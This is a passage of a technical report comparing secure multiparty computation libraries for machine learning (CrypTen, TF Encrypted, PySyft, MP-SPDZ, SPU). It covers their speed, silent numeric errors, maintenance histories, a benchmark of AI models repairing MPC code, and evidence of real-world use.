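| ReLU on 8 numbers | 0.048 | 2.541 |
| ReLU on 32 numbers | 0.048 | 8.101 |
| GELU on 32 numbers | 0.065 | 8.109 |
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Linear regression, 500 features | 0.079 | 0.078 |

SPU was slower than Concrete-ML on the smallest matrices and on every linear regression. SPU's times hardly changed with the size of the task, which suggests that they consisted mostly of a fixed overhead of about 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. Concrete-ML has a lower initial overhead, but its times grow quickly with task size, and by 500 features it was only slightly faster at regression. For activation functions, SPU was 33 to 168 times faster than Concrete-ML.

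The results for convolutional networks are not directly comparable, because SPU processed colour images of 112 × 112 pixels with 64-bit numbers, while Concrete-ML processed images of at most 32 × 32 with six- or eight-bit numbers. Taubert and colleagues limited the image size because Concrete-ML was so slow, and some of its predictions still took over three hours. They expect a real network connection between the parties to slow SPU down and GPUs to help Concrete-ML more than SPU, which could narrow the speed gap in practice.

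### Why these times don't give a ranking

Which of two libraries is faster can depend on the network alone. In Ma and colleagues' table, MP-SPDZ is more than three times as fast as TF Encrypted on the local network but less than half as fast on the wide-area one. They suggest that MP-SPDZ computes more efficiently on each machine, while TensorFlow's scheduling works better over slow connections.

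The threat model can matter even more. Keller used MP-SPDZ to multiply two lists of 100,000 numbers element by element and add up the products, all on one computer. This took 0.03 seconds with three semi-honest parties and an honest majority, and 67 seconds with a version of SPDZ that also withstands malicious parties in a dishonest majority. Comparing CrypTen's time on P100 GPUs with a dealer to SPU's time on four CPU cores with an honest majority therefore shows little about which library is better written, because both the hardware and the threat model differ.

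For a planned application, the amount of data sent is often a better guide than somebody else's running time. Liu and colleagues measured 2.1 gigabytes of communication for one input to BERT-Base. There are eight bits in a byte, so that is 16.8 gigabits:

- At 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes 1.68 seconds.
- At 1 gigabit per second, it takes 16.8 seconds.
- At 352 megabits per second, the speed of their simulated wide-area network, it takes about 48 seconds.

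Each communication round also adds a delay. If every round takes 40 milliseconds, 1,000 rounds add 40 seconds, however little data they carry. Processing many inputs together spreads the delay over all of them, but it does not always reduce the data sent per input. In Knott and colleagues' image classifiers, that amount stayed the same because most of the traffic came from the intermediate results for each image. A faster processor reduces neither the delay nor the amount of data sent. BERT-Base needs only tens of milliseconds without MPC, and Liu and colleagues consider even the faster kinds of MPC too slow to be practical for real-world services.

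### Wrong answers without an error message

Fixed-point numbers have a much smaller range than the floating-point numbers used in ordinary machine learning. In the toy ring of 65,536 numbers with a scale of 16, the number 12 becomes 192, and 192 × 192 is 36,864. That is in the upper half of the ring, so the parties read it as −28,672, and 12 × 12 comes out as −112 instead of 144. With CrypTen's 64-bit ring and scale of 2^16, a product overflows only when it exceeds about two billion. Numbers much smaller than 2^−16, such as e^−12, become zero.

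Local truncation, where each party divides its own share, fails with a probability of about x/Q, where x is the number being truncated and Q is the size of the ring. For the first section's example product in a 64-bit ring, that is one in 1.3 billion, but a large network truncates many numbers. If it truncated ten million numbers of that size for each input, about one input in 130 would have a failure. Values 1,000 times larger would fail 1,000 times as often. A failure in the toy ring put the result off by 256. In the 64-bit ring, the error would be 2^32, or more than four billion, which could easily change a prediction.

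Such errors are hard to trace. Knott and colleagues warn that wrap-around errors may appear only when several parties take part, and no single party can detect them from its own shares. A developer can compare the secure computation with an unprotected one on test data, but the test data may not trigger a rare failure.

Some errors come from how a library represents and rounds numbers. Liu and colleagues found that when CrypTen adds a public fraction to a hidden number, it rounds the fraction to the hidden number's scale. If that scale is 1, as it can be for the result of a comparison, 0.4 rounds to 0 and the hidden number doesn't change. In SPU, functions that rely on the internal format of floating-point numbers can give wrong results. Ma and colleagues give JAX's generator of normally distributed random numbers as an example. MP-SPDZ rounds randomly unless the user switches to rounding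 to the nearest value, so it can produce a different decision tree each time it trains on the same data.

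## Who has maintained the software, and where has it been used?

Developers were still updating MP-SPDZ and SPU in 2026, so users have someone to report errors to. Meta's public work on CrypTen had declined to routine maintenance by 2023, and PySyft's main package no longer includes MPC. The last major change on record for TF Encrypted is its move to TensorFlow 2.

| Project | Main backer | Start | Latest known release | Latest known change |
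|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | Meta | October 2019 | 0.4.1, still the latest in November 2026 | October 2024 |
| TF Encrypted | Dropout Labs (later Cape Privacy), then also Alibaba | 2017 or 2018 | A TensorFlow 2 version, newer than 0.8.0 | April 2024 or earlier |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Had MPC by 2019 | 0.9.5, with test versions of 0.9.6 up to mid-2025 | July 2025 |
| MP-SPDZ | Data61 | 2018 | The release that repaired Rep4, out by July 2026 | 2026 |
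| SPU | Ant Group | September 2021 | 0.9.5, still the latest in November 2026 | March 2026 |

The last column depends on when somebody last recorded each project's state, so later changes are possible.

### CrypTen and TF Encrypted

Facebook (now Meta) released CrypTen on 10 October 2019. Facebook AI (2019) announced the library as a research tool that needed more safeguards before production use. It also expected to add homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor. Seven years later, CrypTen's page on PyPI, the main archive of Python packages, still lists MPC as the only method and Python 3.7 as the version to use, although Python's developers stopped supporting that version in 2023.

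The activity log of Facebook Research, Meta's GitHub account for research code, lists 18 commits (saved changes) to CrypTen between April 2023 and May 2024. Most of those with a readable description concern formatting, type annotations or build settings. One deletes the configuration for an automated testing service. The closest to a functional change, from August 2023, replaces outdated PyTorch functions. Meta manages the code internally and a bot copies changes to GitHub, so the log may omit unpublished work. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last public change to 19 October 2024. Meta had not archived the repository (made it read-only) by the end of that month.

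TF Encrypted began as a side project of the cryptographer Morten Dahl. In *Growing TF Encrypted*, Dahl (2019) announced that the project was moving to its own GitHub organisation so that more companies would contribute. Dahl kept the final say on disputed decisions. Dropout Labs, which later became Cape Privacy, employed several of the other main developers.

Dahl's plans for 2019 included support for TensorFlow 2 and an interface modelled on Keras, TensorFlow's simpler way of building networks, and TF Encrypted gained both. According to its README, the switch to TensorFlow 2 was necessary because TensorFlow 1 had very few users left and nobody maintained it. Programs that rely on TensorFlow 1 features no longer run on the new version of TF Encrypted, and the README refers their owners to the older version 0.8.0. By then Alibaba Gemini Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Alibaba,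 had joined the project and written the introductory tutorial.

Parts of the README were out of date by April 2024. Its roadmap still listed the "upcoming TensorFlow 2.0" as a goal, although the same page explained that the switch was complete. The developers also warned that they had postponed some practical security issues, and that parts of TensorFlow's networking did not seem sufficiently hardened against malicious users. Such weaknesses could expose a deployment even if the MPC protocol were sound.

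### How PySyft moved away from MPC

In 2019, OpenMined used PySyft's own MPC code to train the digit classifier described above. That December, OpenMined announced that it would also connect PySyft to CrypTen. According to OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft*, PySyft starts the computation on each party's machine and gives the parties the information they need to connect to one another. CrypTen then runs the protocol over its own connections, and PySyft collects the results.

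In OpenMined's demonstration, Alice holds a trained model and Bob holds images. A coordinator, who has neither the model nor the images, starts the computation and gets back labels for 100 of the images. PySyft also let users search for data by tags instead of file names, and send a model to a party that didn't know the model's architecture in advance.

Sending functions to other people's machines was harder, because a function can contain any code. OpenMined built two ways to do it. A "Plan" runs the function once on dummy input and sends only a list of the operations performed, so the operations in a loop that runs five times are listed five times. A "Jail" sends the source code itself and runs it in a restricted environment. Jails supported more of CrypTen's features at the time, but OpenMined considered Plans safer.

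In November 2020 OpenMined started a separate MPC library called SyMPC. According to its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SyMPC*, it adds MPC to PySyft 0.3 and later, which implies that 0.3 was the first version without MPC of its own. SyMPC offers four protocols, and according to its documentation two of them, ABY3 and Falcon, provide malicious security with three parties. None of the other PySyft code discussed here has that protection. But the developers call SyMPC a prototype and advise against using it in production, and it had 180 open issues when they last changed it, in August 2024.

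A year after starting SyMPC, OpenMined declared the older PySyft deprecated and warned that programs written for it were unlikely to work. It announced version 0.6.0 as a "data centric" library for production use. OpenMined didn't explain in the notice why MPC had left the core package. One plausible reason is that many researchers want to study data held by a single organisation, which can run their code on its own server at normal speed and check the result before releasing it. Such a study needs MPC only if the researcher also wants to keep something secret, such as a model.

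Later releases fit the new purpose. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft* lists work on databases, error messages, email notifications and request approval for versions 0.9.1 and 0.9.2. Ecosyste.ms gives 15 July 2025 as the date of the last change to the repository. OpenMined's newer packages on PyPI mostly support SyftBox, and one connects SyftBox datasets to AI models in secure enclaves. Unlike MPC, which relies on parties not colluding, an enclave relies on the processor to keep data hidden.

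### MP-SPDZ and SPU

MP-SPDZ grew out of SPDZ-2, which Ecosyste.ms lists as its source and which came from cryptographers at the University of Bristol as a research code base. The title of a November 2024 talk, *MP-SPDZ at 6* (Keller, 2024), puts the start of MP-SPDZ in 2018. The number of protocol variants rose from just over 30 in 2020 to more than 40 by the time of the talk.

According to Data61's *Releases*, a version from May 2025 added a new group of protocols and made truncation in Rep3 more efficient. The version of 24 December 2025 added functions for the language model BERT, a compiler estimate of the communication required and a fix for a minor security weakness. Its listed changes do not include the repair of Rep4, so the release with that repair must be newer.

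Much of this depends on Marcel Keller of Data61, who wrote the 2020 paper alone and was still presenting the project four years later. Only one of the seven changes in the December notes, the BERT functions, is credited to an outside contributor. Others do contribute, and anyone may copy the code and continue developing it. But Keller would be difficult to replace, because a newcomer would need to understand dozens of protocols as well as a compiler and a virtual machine.

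SPU, which is part of Ant Group's SecretFlow collection of privacy software, has a larger team. Ten people wrote its 2023 paper, and the SecretFlow project credits Alibaba Gemini Lab, which also worked on TF Encrypted, with significant contributions. The first entry in SecretFlow's changelog dates from September 2021, and the public repository followed in July 2022. SPU's developers expect most people to use it through SecretFlow.

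SPU's developers published a test version of 0.10 in SecretFlow's package archive on 11 December 2025. Almost a year later, 0.9.5 was still the latest stable release. SecretFlow's GitHub page shows an update on 20 March 2026, so work had not stopped in between.

### Is SPU the only one left?

In May 2026 Taubert and colleagues judged SPU the only MPC framework made for machine learning that was not deprecated. They considered the general-purpose framework MP-SPDZ a workable alternative, but much harder to use. They gave SPU the lowest of three possible marks for maintenance because it received few commits per month, most of which updated documentation, upgraded dependencies or fixed bugs. They also gave its documentation the lowest mark, partly because some of it exists only in Chinese.

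SPU got full marks for maintenance in an automated check from August 2025, recorded at Ecosyste.ms, which counted 22 commits in 90 days. This is compatible with the assessment by Taubert and colleagues, who also looked at what the commits contained. Both assessments could miss some of the work. Several entries in SecretFlow's *Releases* notes for spring 2024 read only "Repo sync", which suggests that developers work in another copy of the code and transfer changes in batches. The same notes list a correction to random-number seeding, a faster conversion from binary to arithmetic shares in Cheetah, and many automatic dependency updates.

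Taubert and colleagues' verdict on SPU's competitors holds up among frameworks backed by a company, although "deprecated" is too strong a word for some of them. OpenMined formally deprecated the old PySyft, but Meta's page for CrypTen contains no such notice, and "dormant" describes that library better. There is also at least one newer framework, CrypTorch, a compiler derived from CrypTen and maintained by a laboratory at Penn State. Liu and colleagues present it as an MPC framework for both running and training PyTorch models, but it comes from a single university group, and it is unclear whether it will outlast the research project.

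### What the maintenance work consists of

*MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) collected 7,305 pull requests (proposed code changes) from CrypTen, TF Encrypted, MP-SPDZ, PySyft and the main SecretFlow repository. SPU has its own repository, so the SecretFlow figures mostly reflect the software around SPU.

| Repository | Pull requests | Repair tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| PySyft | 5,840 | 34 |
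| SecretFlow | 658 | 26 |
| TF Encrypted | 461 | 43 |
| CrypTen | 236 | 61 |
| MP-SPDZ | 110 | 41 |

An AI agent sorted the pull requests and kept 1,175 (about 16 percent) as relevant to cryptography. It classified 596 with confidence and passed the other 579 to people for review. Most of the excluded requests concerned test configuration or the outer layers of the software.

Counting pull requests is a poor way to compare the projects. PySyft has 80 percent of the pull requests, but much of its recent work is unrelated to MPC. MP-SPDZ has the fewest, but its maintainers often change the code without opening a pull request.

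Zhang and colleagues turned 205 of the changes into tasks to test whether AI could take over some repairs. A model received a description of the problem and the relevant source files, and had one attempt to return corrected files. The researchers ran ordinary tests on these files. For patches that passed, they also compared the secure computation's output with a plaintext calculation and searched the code for dangerous patterns, such as revealing secret values inside a loop.

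They tested eight models in March and April 2026:

| Model | Passed ordinary tests | Also passed security and accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 (22.9%) | 33 (16.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 (21.0%) | 35 (17.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 (19.5%) | 24 (11.7%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini solved fewer tasks. CrypTen was the easiest library, probably because its code resembles ordinary PyTorch. The best models solved at most two of 41 tasks on MP-SPDZ, which has its own programming language.

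The security check may be too strict in places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a CrypTen function named decrypt_model, which reveals a model's parameters one after another in a loop. They count this as a leak, but a function with that name should reveal the parameters. Some rejected patches may therefore have been safe. A patch can also pass the ordinary tests and still expose data.

The models could not run the code or revise their answers, and their developers have since released stronger models, so the results are a poor guide to what a current AI agent could repair. They still suggest that maintainers who accept AI-written patches for MPC software should check more than whether the tests pass.

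### Evidence of use outside research

Research is the best-documented use of these libraries. A team used TF Encrypted for its winning entry in iDASH 2019, a competition on protecting genomic data, and other researchers used it to measure which neural-network designs suit encrypted computation. De Viti and colleagues used MP-SPDZ to compare protocols. The LLaMA-7B experiment described earlier ran on SPU, whose developers also list Ditto, a 2024 method for running BERT and GPT-2 with lower-precision numbers, among their papers. All six people who wrote the Ditto paper also worked on the original SPU paper, so it is weak evidence that others have adopted SPU. Taubert and colleagues' benchmarks are an independent use of SPU, but they are also research.

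Facebook appears to have gone a step further and tried CrypTen internally. Its researchers trained contextual bandits, which are models that choose among options based on the situation and learn from the resulting reward. Recommendation systems often use them. In the version Facebook AI described in 2019, each party contributes information hidden from the others. A hidden model picks an option, which only the party that will act on it can see. Another party receives the reward, such as a click, and enters it in hidden form so that the model can learn. MPC was clearly part of this work, though the example Facebook published with CrypTen trains on handwritten digits rather than user data.

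Two years later, Lin (2021) went beyond the earlier account in *ELI5*, a short introduction on Facebook's developer blog, writing that these models "help improve features such as Facebook's ranking algorithm" without revealing users' personal data. If the models were choosing what users saw, this would be production use. But the post describes CrypTen as a research tool and gives no date, scale or data source. It also doesn't identify the parties, and if Facebook controlled all of them, secret sharing would not have hidden the data from Facebook. The statement comes from the company itself, and without these details it is evidence of an internal trial but not of routine production use.

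According to its release notes, PySyft 0.9.1 was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help, so pilots with that help were possible. Such a pilot, for example one in which outside auditors study a company's AI system, would be evidence that PySyft was used to run approved code on the data owner's server. It would count as a use of MPC only if the participants had added SyMPC or another MPC library. An audit inside a secure enclave would not count as a use of MPC.

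Accounts of SecretFlow in production need the same care, because SecretFlow offers other techniques besides MPC. These include federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares model updates, as well as secure enclaves, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. A bank could run SecretFlow every day without using SPU. To establish routine use of MPC, Ant Group or a customer would have to state that SPU processed the data, which protocol it ran and which organisations controlled the computing parties. A customer's confirmation would be stronger evidence than Ant Group's, since Ant Group has an interest in promoting its own software.

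SecretFlow's developers have at least prepared for production use. They maintain Kuscia, a system that schedules joint computations across several organisations' machines. Their warning against using SPU in production covers only the bundled demonstration module, while the warnings for CrypTen, TF Encrypted and SyMPC apply to the whole library. Kyster and colleagues judged that no open-source MPC code was good enough for production, but companies sometimes deploy software that specialists consider unready.

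GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or endorse a project, can't replace this evidence because they don't show that anybody ran the software. PySyft has about 30 times as many stars as SPU, but its purpose changed while it was gaining them.
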